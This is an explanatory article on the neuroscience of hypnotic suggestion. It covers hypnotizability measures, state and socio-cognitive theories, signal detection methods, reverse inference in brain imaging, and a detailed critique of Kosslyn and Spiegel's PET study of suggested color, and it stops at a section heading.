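# Does Hypnotic Suggestion Change Brain Processing or Only What People Report?

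## What is hypnotic suggestion, and why were brain scans brought in?

A hypnotist tells a woman looking at a gray picture that it is full of color, and she says she can see the colors. Either she now sees something different, or she sees the same gray picture and describes it differently.

Arguments about cases like hers are old. The modern idea of hypnosis goes back to the physician Franz Mesmer, who claimed to heal people by "animal magnetism", and to nineteenth-century writers such as James Braid. Part of the trouble is that writers use "hypnosis" for both a procedure and the condition of mind it supposedly brings about, as Leo and Wheatcroft (2026) point out in *State or non-state*. The dispute is over whether that condition exists.

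### The procedure and the people who respond to it

The procedure begins with an induction. In research and therapy, the hypnotist usually tells the person to concentrate on an object or a sound, listen to the hypnotist's voice, close their eyes and relax, and uses a countdown to mark how deep into hypnosis they have gone. Discover's *Hypnosis*, a magazine feature on hypnosis in medicine, opens with a short induction. On the count of one the patient looks up, on two she closes her eyes and takes a deep breath, and on three she breathes out and imagines floating in a bath or a lake. Relaxation is common but optional, and some hypnotists use "active alert" instructions instead.

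The person then hears suggestions, which are statements that invite them to experience something as happening by itself. "Raise your arm" is an instruction, whereas "Your arm is getting so light that it is floating upward" is a suggestion. People who respond to it typically report that the arm went up on its own. According to *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, this feeling of involuntariness is the central feature common to all hypnotic responses.

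A posthypnotic suggestion is given during hypnosis and takes effect afterwards, usually on a cue. The British Psychological Society describes a patient with synaesthesia, a condition in which one perception triggers another, who saw colors whenever she looked at faces. After a posthypnotic suggestion, she said the colors had gone away. Her results on a color-naming task were consistent with this, since faces had interfered with her naming of colors before the suggestion and no longer did. This is only one patient, but the task provides evidence beyond her own report.

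People differ widely in how many suggestions they respond to, and researchers call this trait hypnotizability. De Pascalis (2024), in *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability*, notes that most researchers consider it stable over a lifetime, although some have found that it varies within a day or that people can modify it. Researchers usually measure it with the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C, from 1962. After an induction, the hypnotist gives twelve test suggestions. According to *Hypnotizability and Disordered Personality Styles in Cluster A Personality Disorders*, two are simple suggestions of movement, two are "challenges", in which the person tries to do something the hypnotist has just said she cannot do, and eight concern perception, memory or thinking.

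London Hypnotherapy UK, a hypnotherapy business, names the items, and its list fits that breakdown. In the movement items, a hand sinks or two hands drift apart. In the challenges, an arm is too rigid to bend or will not move at all. In the other eight, the person hears a mosquito, notices a taste, has a dream, goes back in age to her school days, fails to smell ammonia, hears a voice, fails to see something in plain view, and finally forgets the session.

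The hypnotist uses fixed criteria to award one point for each suggestion the person passes, so scores run from 0 to 12. *Neurophenomenology of near-death experience memory in hypnotic recall* classes people who score 8 or more as highly hypnotizable ("highs"), 5 to 7 as medium, and 4 or less as low. The criteria have to be based on what the hypnotist can observe, which is what the person does and says. The scale is therefore good at finding people who respond to suggestions, but it cannot by itself show whether any of them heard the suggested mosquito.

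Nautilus' *Are You Hypnotizable?* reports that about 10 percent of the population responds well to hypnosis. *No Association Between Hypnotizability and Basal Ganglia Morphometry* reports that about 15 percent of people score at each end of the range and 70 percent in the middle, but those figures come from Form A, an older Stanford scale made up mostly of movement items. Form C contains harder suggestions, so a score of 8 on it is probably rarer.

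This scarcity affects how researchers choose participants. For *Hypnotic induction is followed by state-like changes*, researchers in London screened students in groups with a similar scale, the Harvard, then retested the most and least responsive individually on Form C. They kept people who scored at least 9 on both tests or at most 3 on both, leaving 12 highs and 11 lows. Small samples from the two ends of the scale are normal in this field, and we can learn little from them about the large majority of people in between.

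### A special state or an ordinary role

In 2015 the American Psychological Association defined hypnosis as a "state of consciousness involving focused attention and reduced peripheral awareness" in which people respond more readily to suggestion. This is the state view, or close to it, which holds that the induction brings on a condition different in kind from ordinary waking life and that this condition explains the responses. The Stanford psychiatrist David Spiegel supports the state view. He grants that suggestion is powerful by itself but thinks hypnosis magnifies it.

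Non-state, or "socio-cognitive", theorists explain the same responses by expectation, motivation, imagination, attention and conformity. *Exploring the Role of Conscious and Unconscious Processes in Hypnosis* summarizes the model of the psychologist Nicholas Spanos, in which hypnosis is a social situation where the subject chooses to take on the role of a hypnotized person, then deliberately narrows her attention and becomes absorbed in what the hypnotist describes.

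Leo and Wheatcroft state explicitly that non-state theorists accept that experience changes during hypnosis. These theorists attribute the change to normal psychological mechanisms, and they aren't accusing anyone of fraud. For example, someone who expects her arm to rise, wants the session to go well and vividly pictures the arm rising may really feel it rise.

Irving Kirsch, a psychologist on the non-state side, likes to use a pocket watch to show that suggestion can work without a trance. A person holds the end of the chain between thumb and forefinger, keeps the hand as steady as possible, and imagines the watch swinging from side to side. The watch starts to swing because tiny muscles in the fingers follow the thought without the person noticing. This happens without an induction, so a trance can't be the cause. But this is about the easiest suggestion there is, and it doesn't show that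 people can see colors in a gray picture as readily without an induction as with one.

In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, the psychologist John Kihlstrom describes a 1961 experiment in which Weitzenhoffer and Sjoberg compared responses to 17 varied suggestions with and without hypnosis. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, so largely the same people responded in both conditions. But the induction also raised the average response by 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect by the usual conventions. In *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?*, Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues (2025) cite later work, call the gain small and suggest that expectancy and motivation may account for it. Expectancy could play a role because people who have just gone through an induction know they are meant to be hypnotized.

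Their own experiment separated the induction from the expectation of being hypnotized. They played four six-minute recordings to each of 46 people who had never studied hypnosis. Two were conventional inductions, one based on relaxation and one on confusion. The other two were shams, one of them white noise. The researchers presented one conventional recording and one sham as effective hypnotic inductions, and the other two as control procedures that could not induce hypnosis. After each recording, the listeners sat with closed eyes for five minutes and then rated from 0 to 10 how deeply hypnotized they had been.

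The label made a big difference. The relaxation induction averaged 6.0 when labeled "hypnosis" and 2.8 when labeled "control". White noise averaged 5.4 and 3.4, so noise labeled "hypnosis" scored higher than a real induction labeled "control". After the researchers allowed for the label and for what people expected, the conventional inductions still came out about one point deeper, mostly because the second sham scored low. When they looked only at the trials in which the deception had apparently worked, a little over half of the total, that advantage disappeared and the data favored no difference.

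Kekecs and colleagues also recorded the brain's electrical activity throughout and examined features that earlier studies had linked to hypnosis. Neither the label nor the type of induction had a clear effect on any of them, and for most features the data favored no effect. This is only moderate evidence against the state view, because the study was exploratory and earlier studies disagree so much about these features that the features may be poor markers of anything. The study also tested only inductions, not what happens when a hypnotist goes on to suggest a color or a numb arm.

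### Why reports were not enough

People's ratings of how deeply hypnotized they are, like statements such as "I can see colors", are self-reports. Researchers can identify sleep stages from physiological recordings, whatever the sleeper says afterwards, but nobody has managed to define hypnosis independently of what people say about it, as *Is Hypnotic Induction Necessary to Experience Hypnosis* points out. Jensen, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) write in *New directions in hypnosis research* that psychologists and neuroscientists traditionally distrusted subjects who reported profound changes in perception. Brain imaging offered a way to check those reports.

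The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn had this kind of doubt about an experiment by Spiegel, who had told hypnotized people that their forearms were numb and given them light electric shocks at the wrist. Their brain waves resembled those of people who had received a much weaker shock. Kosslyn knew of many subjects who had simply copied what they took to be hypnotic behavior, and he told Discover that when he saw the data he wondered, "Is it just playacting?" He and Spiegel then worked together on a scanning experiment with suggested color.

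Whether hypnosis is a special state is a separate question from whether a suggestion changes processing, meaning how the brain handles the picture or the shock itself before the person chooses an answer. A scientist can reject the special state and still accept that suggestion changes processing. Kirsch comes close to this position. He told Discover that the color experiments show that people "are really experiencing the effects of hypnotic suggestion", but he denied that they show a trance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also cites work in which suggestions produced corresponding brain changes without any induction. It is also conceivable that hypnosis is a distinct state whose only effect is to make people more willing to agree with the hypnotist.

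The two questions also need different comparisons. To study the state, a researcher compares people after an induction with the same people without one, giving no further suggestions in either condition. To study the effect of a suggestion, she keeps the induction the same or leaves it out, and varies only the suggestion. If she gives one group both and another group neither, any difference between their brains could come from either.

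Scans have settled little about the first comparison. *The Existence of a Hypnotic State Revealed by Eye Movements* reported in 2011 that imaging studies of induction alone had produced conflicting results, and De Pascalis found in 2024 that results were still inconsistent. Even a consistent difference would be open to dispute, since concentrating, relaxing and imagining things also change brain activity, and non-state theorists say that hypnotized people are doing these things. Jensen and colleagues, thirteen researchers who had met in Paris in 2015, recommended shifting resources from the state dispute to clinical treatment and the brain mechanisms of hypnotic responses.

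They were more confident about suggestion. They concluded that subjects "are not merely pretending", because the brain changes occur in regions that serve the function in question, such as pain regions when the suggestion concerns pain. Whether the scans justify that conclusion depends on the individual experiments. Even if suggestion does change processing, it could be the hypnotized person who deliberately causes the change. According to cold control theory, for instance, hypnotized people produce the response on purpose but are unaware of intending it.

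### What the instruments measure

Positron emission tomography (PET) measures blood flow, which increases in active brain tissue because it uses more oxygen and glucose. The participant inhales or is injected with a radioactive tracer, and detectors around the head pick up gamma rays that show where the tracer has gone. Researchers take one measurement during a control task and another during the task of interest, then subtract the first from the second. The result shows where activity differs, to within roughly a centimeter in older scanners. A single reading takes minutes, long enough for a person to look at a picture, think about it and give an answer many times over, so PET is poor at showing when activity occurs. The radiation limits how often anyone can take part.

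Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also relies on changes in the blood, but it needs no tracer. Hemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference. Researchers can take many images of the same person, typically one every second or two, each made up of blocks a few millimeters wide. The blood response limits the timing because it lags behind nerve activity by several seconds.

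Both methods show which brain regions are active during a task, but as De Pascalis points out, they don't show which of those regions the task requires.

Event-related potentials (ERPs) come from electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity directly. The response to a single picture or shock is tiny compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers present the stimulus many times, line up the recordings at the moment it began, and average them. The average is a series of peaks and troughs timed in milliseconds, precise enough to separate activity a tenth of a second after a picture appears from activity half a second after it. ERPs are poor at showing where activity occurs, because different patterns of activity inside the brain can produce the same pattern at the scalp, and variations in skull thickness distort it further.

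## How can a brain measure tell a changed perception from a changed report?

A change in brain activity after a suggestion does not by itself show that perception changed, because a false report has causes in the brain too. If the woman with the gray picture simply decides to say that she sees color, her brain must differ in some way from when she called the picture gray, and a sensitive enough instrument will detect the difference. That difference can help explain her answer only if we know where and when it occurs, what pattern it forms, and which pattern each explanation predicts.

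### Five ways to arrive at the same answer

In a hypothetical experiment, the woman looks at many pictures, some gray and some faintly tinted, and says after each whether it had color. After the suggestion, she says "colored" more often.

She may be knowingly giving a false report. The gray pictures look as gray as before, but she wants to help the hypnotist or doesn't want to seem a poor subject. This is the "playacting" that worried Kosslyn. If so, her brain's response to the picture should stay the same, and any change in brain activity should come from choosing and producing the answer.

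She may instead have shifted her criterion, so that she now needs weaker evidence of color to say "colored". She need not be lying, since a faint tint is hard to judge and she has reason to expect color. Here too, her brain's response to the picture should stay the same. A shifted criterion explains reports about borderline pictures well, but it is a poor explanation when someone looks at a plainly gray picture and describes vivid reds and blues.

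A participant may be looking or attending differently. People can squint, let their eyes drift out of focus or think about something else, which changes the brain's response to the picture, possibly from the earliest stages. But this should affect the response to everything about the picture, including its shapes as well as its color. *Feeling Safe With Hypnosis* describes an experiment in which the hypnotist suggested that a wooden board blocked the view of a screen. The experimenter checked that participants kept their eyes open throughout, but their minds could still have wandered.

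Another possibility is that the woman is using ordinary mental imagery. Most people can picture a gray banana as yellow without hypnosis, and they know they are doing it. If she does the same, brain regions that handle color may become active even though her brain still processes the picture as gray. Her scan should then look like that of someone who imagines color when asked to.

Finally, the suggestion may have changed how her brain processes the picture. If so, activity in the regions that handle color should change before she chooses an answer, and in the same direction as when a color picture actually replaces a gray one. She should also do better or worse on tasks that depend on color, even when she would rather not.

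Several of these can be true at once. A person may imagine color, attend less to the picture and become more inclined to say "colored", and the scan will then show a mixture of these effects.

### What the answers themselves can show

Signal detection theory is the standard method for separating how well people tell two stimuli apart from how ready they are to give a particular answer. It assumes that each picture produces an internal response, which can be treated as a number for how colored the picture seems. The number varies from trial to trial because the nervous system is noisy. Tinted pictures produce higher numbers on average than gray ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The person says "colored" whenever the number exceeds a cutoff, called her criterion.

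Two proportions are needed. Hits are the tinted pictures that she calls colored, and false alarms are the gray pictures that she calls colored. Sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) are then:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. So z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84. A d' of 0 means she can't tell the pictures apart. A negative c means she leans toward answering "colored".

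Suppose that before the suggestion she calls 80 of 100 tinted pictures colored, and 20 of 100 gray ones. Her d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and her c is 0. After the suggestion she calls 93 of the tinted pictures colored and 42 of the gray ones. Since z(.93) is 1.48 and z(.42) is −0.20, d' is still 1.68, but c has moved to −0.64. She tells the pictures apart as well as before but is much more inclined to say "colored". This shift lowers her percentage of correct answers from 80 to about 75, so the drop doesn't mean that she sees less well.

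This doesn't show that the pictures look the same to her and only her decision rule has changed, though many researchers would conclude that it does. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) explains why. The formula for c gives the position of the cutoff relative to the two distributions, not its absolute position. If the woman lowers her cutoff by 0.64, she will produce 93 hits and 42 false alarms. She will produce the same numbers, while accurately reporting what she sees, if her cutoff stays where it is and every picture, gray or tinted, looks 0.64 more colored to her.

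In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails at its ends than with inward-pointing ones, and nearly everyone accepts that the effect is perceptual. Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers who judged whether lines of 5 and 7 cm were "long", using a fixed cutoff of 6 cm. The tails shifted the average perceived length by 13 percent in either direction. This changed c, the measure of response bias, but not d', the measure of sensitivity. A second simulation with accurate perception and a moving cutoff gave similar values, so c and d' could not distinguish a change in perception from a change in the cutoff.

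They make an exception for experiments in which some trials contain no signal, where a perceptual effect that acts only on the signal will change d'. This helps little with suggested color, because the hypnotist wants people to see color on the trials that contain none.

Researchers have looked for tasks that can separate biased perception from biased answers. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida et al. (2023) showed people a line, then asked them either to say whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line or to reproduce its length. Participants learned which task they had only after the line had disappeared. The researchers biased the answers with Müller-Lyer arrowheads, heavier penalties for one kind of mistake, or by showing one kind of line more often. All three biased the "longer or shorter" judgments (by 0.67,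 1.08 and 0.79 standard deviations, respectively). Only the arrowheads biased the reproductions, by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with −0.12 for the penalties and 0.15 for showing one kind of line more often. So penalties and expectations changed people's answers but apparently not how long the lines looked.

This design is good, but it works poorly for hypnosis. Nobody had told those participants that the lines would look longer. A hypnotized person who has been told this has a motive to reproduce the line as longer, so the reproduction becomes another report. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues also tried to identify the kind of bias from reaction times alone. The illusion and the other two manipulations produced different reaction-time patterns, but the differences were not clear enough to classify a new case.

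Another approach is to make the test hard to fake. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) describes observers who judged whether a dot lay above or below a line through two other dots. When they followed a rule to answer "up" whenever they were unsure, their answers shifted just as they would in a real illusion, with no loss of precision. Morgan and colleagues therefore recommend designs in which no simple rule can produce the effect. In one, observers stared at two patterns moving in opposite directions and then judged which of two briefly shown patterns moved faster. The directions of the brief patterns varied at random among four combinations, so a rule like "choose the top one" would not have given consistent results. The observers' answers were consistent and fitted a real aftereffect in which patterns moving the same way as before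 looked slower.

A changed perception and a belief about perception can also predict different answers. A defect in El Greco's eyes can't explain the stretched figures in his paintings, as people once thought, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. *Perceiving Time Differences When You Should Not* applied this reasoning to reports that hypnosis distorts time. Participants reported a distortion in the condition where a real one should have cancelled out, and none in the ordinary condition, where it should have shown up. In the debriefing, 17 of 21 said that hypnosis slows time, and the distortion they expected matched the one in their answers. Because the researchers asked about these beliefs only afterwards, they can't prove that the beliefs came first, but it is hard to see how a changed sense of time could have produced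 this pattern of reports.

A fall in d', like a shift in c, can come from a changed report, because people can do badly on purpose. Franz, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Suggested deafness during hypnosis and simulation of hypnosis*, asked 24 highs and 24 lows to press a button whenever they heard a target tone, which made up a tenth of 500 tones. In one condition they hypnotized the participants and suggested that earplugs blocked the sound. In another they skipped the induction and asked the same people to pretend to be hypnotized and unable to hear. Participants caught 92 percent of the targets in a control condition, 48 percent under hypnosis and 29 percent while pretending, with false alarms at about 1 percent throughout. Those averages give a d' of roughly 3.7, 2.3 and 1.8. When participants were pretending, their hearing hadn't changed and they rated the tones about as loud as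 in the control condition, but they didn't press the button for most targets.

Doing better than usual on a test is much harder to fake than doing worse, so an improvement is stronger evidence that perception changed. Markmann, Lenz and colleagues (2023), in *Hypnotic suggestions cognitively penetrate tactile perception through top-down modulation of semantic contents*, measured the smallest gap between two pins at which people could feel two points on a fingertip instead of one. They suggested to hypnotized participants that the index finger was becoming five times bigger, and expected finer discrimination. Across the 20 people they analyzed, the threshold averaged about 1.54 mm with this suggestion and 1.64 mm under hypnosis without any suggestion, a statistically significant improvement. Markmann and colleagues conclude that the suggestion altered perception itself. However, the same people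 averaged 1.56 mm without hypnosis, so the suggestion may only have restored effort or attention that had slipped under hypnosis.

### From an active region back to a perception

*Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that answers alone can't show whether the cutoff or the internal responses have moved, and that only a direct measure of the internal state could. In adaptation research, neural recordings have provided such a measure, showing that the sensory response itself shifts after long exposure to a stimulus. A scan of a hypnotized person could in principle do the same, but researchers would have to infer from the location of the activity whether it is a sensory response.

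The inference usually runs like this. A certain region is active when people see color. The region is active in this hypnotized woman. Therefore she is seeing color. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this "reverse inference" and pointed out that it is not logically valid, because the region may also be active for other reasons. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule says how much:

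P(sees color | active) = P(active | sees color) × P(sees color) / [P(active | sees color) × P(sees color) + P(active | doesn't) × P(doesn't)]

P(sees color) is how likely we thought it was before the scan that the person sees color, and the left-hand side is how likely we should think it is afterwards. The result depends mainly on how selective the region is, meaning how much more often it is active when people see color than when they don't.

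Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that researchers associate with language, indicates that a task involves language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, a 20 mm cube in that area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8 percent). If the odds that a task involves language start out even, seeing activity there raises the probability to 69 percent. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, and by convention a factor below 3 is weak evidence. Smaller cubes gave stronger evidence, with a factor of 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube.

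In hypnosis research, activity in a brain region may be strong evidence that a person is seeing color rather than neither seeing nor thinking about it, but weak evidence that she is seeing color rather than imagining it. Say, with invented numbers, that a region becomes active in 80 percent of experiments in which people see color and in 10 percent of those in which they neither see nor think about it. Starting from even odds, activity there raises the probability that the woman sees color to 89 percent. But if the region is also active in 60 percent of experiments in which people only imagine color, and the alternative is that she is imagining it, the same scan raises the probability only to 57 percent.

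Activity in regions with many functions is even harder to interpret. The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds to pain, conflict between possible responses, and other things. If its activity falls after a suggestion of less pain, the person may feel less pain or may have less conflict between responses, and ACC activity alone can't show which.

Poldrack's remedies are to choose small, selective regions, to look at networks of regions together, and to collect behavioral evidence for the same process, which makes that process more probable even before the scan. Henson (2006) proposed a complementary strategy called "forward inference", which uses qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between theories. In our case, researchers would scan the same woman while she sees real color, imagines color on request, and responds to the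 suggestion. If seeing and imagining produce different patterns, they can check which one the pattern during the suggestion resembles. They then don't need to assume what activity in a region means, because they have measured her patterns for seeing and imagining.

The timing of a brain response also helps distinguish perception from report, though it has limits. If the response changes a tenth of a second after a picture appears, the change is unlikely to come from composing an answer to please the hypnotist. It could still come from attention, because the participant heard the suggestion long before the picture appeared and had time to prepare, for instance by directing her attention elsewhere. A late change could reflect either perception or report, since perceiving the picture, recognizing it and deciding what to say about it may all be under way by then.

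### What the control conditions rule out

Most imaging studies of suggestion include some control conditions, and few include all of them. Each removes one or two of the rival explanations.

The most common control is a group of lows who hear the same words. If only highs show a brain change, the cause can't be the hypnotist's voice, the scanner or repeated exposure to the pictures, because lows had those too. Highs and lows may still differ in imagination, attention or eagerness to cooperate. In the deafness experiment, the suggestion cut the lows' hit rate from 94 to 65 percent and the highs' from 92 to 30. When Franz and colleagues asked both groups to pretend to be deaf, the lows' hit rate fell to 32 percent and the highs' to 25. So lows could act deaf, but did so less after the suggestion than when asked to pretend. A group comparison can't explain why the suggestion lowered the highs'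 hit rate more.

Highs also differ from lows outside hypnosis. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* reported that more hypnotizable people give stronger reports of this illusion and of feeling a touch that they only see. It proposes that they are responding to demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell participants what the researcher expects, and that they may do so by producing the experience and not just the expected answer. The evidence is correlational, but if this explanation is right, highs also respond to suggestion in the control conditions, so comparing conditions may underestimate its effect.

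Giving the same suggestion without an induction bears on the dispute about a hypnotic state, but it barely helps show whether perception changed. Franz and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which Barber and coworkers found no significant difference in reported deafness between people who heard the suggestion under hypnosis and people simply told to be deaf. Both groups may have heard less, or both may have gone along with the request.

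An instruction to imagine color tests whether deliberate imagery is enough to explain the effect of a suggestion. If the suggestion changes activity in a color region and the instruction doesn't, ordinary imagery is a poor explanation. But participants may have tried harder after the suggestion, especially if they had guessed which condition was supposed to work. Similar activity in both conditions wouldn't show that only the report changed, since on the non-state view vivid imagining can itself change experience.

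Instructing people to pretend tests whether deliberate false reporting is enough to change a brain measure. Besides counting button presses, Franz and colleagues recorded ERPs. The N1, a component that peaks about 100 milliseconds after a tone and reflects early processing of its physical features, was about the same under hypnosis as in the control condition. The P3b, which they measured from 320 to 470 milliseconds, reflects recognizing a stimulus and treating it as relevant to the task. It shrank under both hypnosis and pretence, with no significant difference between the two. Without the pretence condition, the smaller P3b would have looked like good evidence that hypnotized people process sounds less fully.

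Highs did differ on one measure, rating the tones as quieter after the suggestion but not after pretending. However, the researchers had asked the pretenders to rate the loudness they really felt, and acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the difference came from a real change in hearing or from the different expectations the two conditions created. Any pretence condition is also limited, because acting on request, with the researcher's approval and a possible cash prize for the best performers, may not use the brain in the same way as telling a researcher something untrue or talking oneself into believing it.

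The most useful comparison is a real change in the stimulus, which studies often leave out. Scanning people while they see a truly colored picture, or receive a truly weaker shock, gives researchers a template. They can then check whether suggestion changes activity in the same place and direction, and by how much. *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness* used a similar design for touch. It compared a suggestion that a finger was growing longer with a sensory illusion that makes a finger feel longer, a sham version and a baseline, and measured the effect with a reaching task as well as direct judgments. A match with the template makes a changed perception more plausible, but imagery may produce a weaker copy of the same pattern, so this control works best alongside an imagery instruction.

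### Tests for the studies that follow

- The researchers varied the suggestion and kept the stimulus, the task and the induction the same.
- They chose the brain region in advance, and it is reasonably selective for the feature that the suggestion concerns.
- They measured the response to a real change in the stimulus, and the suggestion moved activity in the same direction.
- The same participants also imagined the effect or pretended to feel it, and the researchers compared those conditions directly with the suggestion.
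- They checked where participants were looking and had some measure of attention.
- The change came early enough, on an instrument with good enough timing, to precede the choice of an answer.
- Performance changed in a way that would be hard to fake, ideally by improving on what the same people could do without hypnosis.

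## Does a suggestion to see color change activity in the brain's color areas?

Kosslyn and Spiegel published their color experiment in 2000, and it became one of the most influential brain studies of hypnosis. They reasoned that people can pretend to see color but can't activate the brain areas that respond to hue by pretending. They chose color because earlier imaging had located those areas, and they used PET partly because the scanner is silent.

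They also wanted to avoid a weakness of earlier ERP work, in which hypnotized people who "saw" an obstruction on one side of their view had smaller brain responses to signals on that side. Looking away or unfocusing the eyes could also shrink a response, but it would not make a gray picture look colored.

### How the experiment worked

Kosslyn's team gave 125 people two tests of hypnotizability, Form C and the Hypnotic Induction Profile, which runs from 0 to 10. They chose eight highly hypnotizable people, six women and two men aged 20 to 35, who scored 10 or 11 on Form C and at least 9 on the Profile. To qualify, candidates also had to say that under hypnosis they could drain the color from a colored pattern they were shown and add color to a gray one.

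The colored pattern was a large rectangle made up of smaller ones, like a painting by Piet Mondrian. The gray version had similar differences in intensity but no differences in hue. In the scanner there were four tasks:

- see the colored pattern as it was
- drain the color from the colored pattern
- see the gray pattern as it was
- add color to the gray pattern

Everyone did all four tasks after a hypnotic induction and all four without one. Half the participants began with the hypnosis block. Each scan lasted a minute, with about ten minutes between scans. The order of tasks also varied, except that the colored pattern always came first so that people knew which colors to add or remove.

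The researchers asked participants under hypnosis to change what they saw as much as possible and to say when they had succeeded. When the participants were not hypnotized, the researchers asked them to try to "remember and visualize" the pattern in its other form, as a control for ordinary mental imagery. The researchers chose this weaker wording because they worried that such highly hypnotizable people might drift into hypnosis if they heard the full suggestion.

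### What happened to blood flow

To find the color areas, the team compared scans of people seeing the colored pattern as colored with scans of people seeing the gray pattern as gray. Real color increased blood flow in several places, including the left and right fusiform gyri, long folds on the underside of the brain. The researchers marked a region with a 10 mm radius on each side and measured its average blood flow in every condition. The figures below are in milliliters per minute per 100 grams of tissue, scaled so that the whole-brain average is 50. Each is an average of scans with and without hypnosis.

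| | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|
| Colored pattern on the screen | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| Gray pattern on the screen | 53.7 | 58.7 |
| Told to see color | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| Told to see gray | 54.0 | 58.1 |

In the left region, the pattern and the instruction both had statistically significant effects. The instruction's effect was about two thirds as large as the effect of real color (1.1 versus 1.7).

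In the left region, however, the instruction made a difference only under hypnosis, which the average of 1.1 does not show. This was the result that mattered most to Kosslyn's team. The effect of the instruction depended strongly on hypnosis, a pattern statisticians call an interaction (F = 21.48, p < .003). The t values that the team reported imply that the instruction changed blood flow by about 1.9 under hypnosis and by about 0.3 without it, and the 0.3 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

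In the color area on the right side of the brain, the instruction changed blood flow by 1.6 on average, and hypnosis did not significantly alter this effect. The pattern on the screen had no significant effect, and blood flow was about the same when people saw real color as when they mentally added color to the gray pattern.

The team concluded that the right region responds to imagery alone, while the left needs "the additional boost provided by hypnosis". They said that hypnosis is a psychological state with its own neural correlates and not just the adoption of a role. Bower, in *Hypnotic hues in the brain*, also reported the study as support for a distinct state.

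### Is this more than playing a role?

The scans are good evidence against simple playacting. If a person saw gray and had merely decided to say "color," there would be no obvious reason for blood flow to increase in a region that responds to hue. The participants' task for the whole minute of the scan was also to keep seeing the pattern as the researchers had asked, not to keep describing it.

But someone who plays the hypnotized role as Spanos described it, by imagining color as hard as she can, may well increase activity in her color areas. The right region suggests this, because participants' blood flow changed there without hypnosis, when the researchers had only asked them to visualize. Deliberate imagining apparently activates color areas even though lying may not, so the case for a distinct state rests on the left region alone.

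One of several problems with the left-region result is that both the induction and the wording differed between the hypnosis scans and the others. Kirsch, Mazzoni and colleagues (2008), in *Slipping into trance*, criticized the team for asking people to "experience" the gray pattern in color under hypnosis but only to "remember" the color otherwise. People probably try harder when asked to make a gray pattern look colored than when asked to remember a colored one. If activating the left region takes more imaginative effort than activating the right, the wording alone could have produced the interaction.

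The selection of participants may also have favored hypnosis. The researchers tried out candidates on the color task after an induction and kept people who said they succeeded. They don't describe any such trial without an induction. So the participants were chosen for their ability to alter the colors under hypnosis and had practiced it, but they had no such selection or practice for the condition without hypnosis. Picking eight people out of 125 limits how far the results apply to everyone else, but this imbalance is more serious because it affects the comparison between the two conditions.

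The statistics are less clear than the figure of 21.48 makes them look. The team found no significant overall interaction between hypnosis and the instruction when they analyzed both regions together. They found one only when they allowed the two sides of the brain to differ, and the evidence for that difference was modest (F = 9.43, p < .02). An analysis with four factors (side, hypnosis, pattern and instruction) tests 15 effects, so it isn't rare for one of them to reach a p-value of about .02 by chance. The team's stated rationale before the experiment was about color areas in general, and it gave no reason to expect that only the left one would need hypnosis.

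The difference between the left and right regions may be due to how far forward they lie rather than which hemisphere they are in. On the standard brain map the researchers used, the right region was 22 mm further forward than the left. Imagery usually affects later stages of visual processing more than earlier ones, and the later stages that handle color lie further forward. That may be why the right region responded to ordinary imagery, and if so, we can learn little about the two hemispheres from the result.

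There is also some circularity in the analysis. The researchers located their regions by finding where real color produced more blood flow than real gray, and then used the same scans to help measure the effect of the instruction. Any measured difference is partly luck, and someone who picks the places with the largest differences picks the luckiest ones too. To see how much this matters, write CC for blood flow when people see the colored pattern as colored, GG for the gray pattern seen as gray, GC for the gray pattern with color added, and CG for the colored pattern with color drained. Then:

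effect of the instruction = ½ [(CC + GC) − (GG + CG)]

effect of the pattern = ½ [(CC + CG) − (GG + GC)]

Choosing regions where CC − GG is large inflates the effects of the instruction and the pattern by the same amount. Subtracting the pattern effect from the instruction effect cancels the inflation and leaves GC − CG, the difference between the two altered scans. This comparison is cleaner because the researchers didn't use those scans to choose their regions. It should be positive if the instruction has a larger effect than the pattern and negative if it has a smaller one.

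In the right region, the difference is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, so the instruction had more effect than the pattern. In the left region, it is 1.1 − 1.7 = −0.6, so the pattern had slightly more effect. The instruction clearly had some effect there too, because the difference would have been about −2.8 if it had none. Under hypnosis alone, the instruction and the pattern probably mattered about equally.

The circularity makes the effects look larger than they are, but it doesn't mean they are absent. It also doesn't explain well why the instruction mattered more under hypnosis, because the researchers seem to have used the unaltered scans from both halves of the session to find the regions, which would have inflated the effect equally in each.

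Two other weaknesses matter less. The team counted a place in the brain as active if its result passed a threshold of p < .001, without fully correcting for the thousands of places they tested. This is tolerable for the color regions, because the team had predicted activity there and earlier studies had found it in similar places. They also scanned eight lows, who could not do the task, and called their blood flow results "inconsistent" but published no figures. Those figures could have shown whether trying and failing to see color also changes activity in the color regions. Without them, the experiment has no usable comparison group.

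### The same words without an induction

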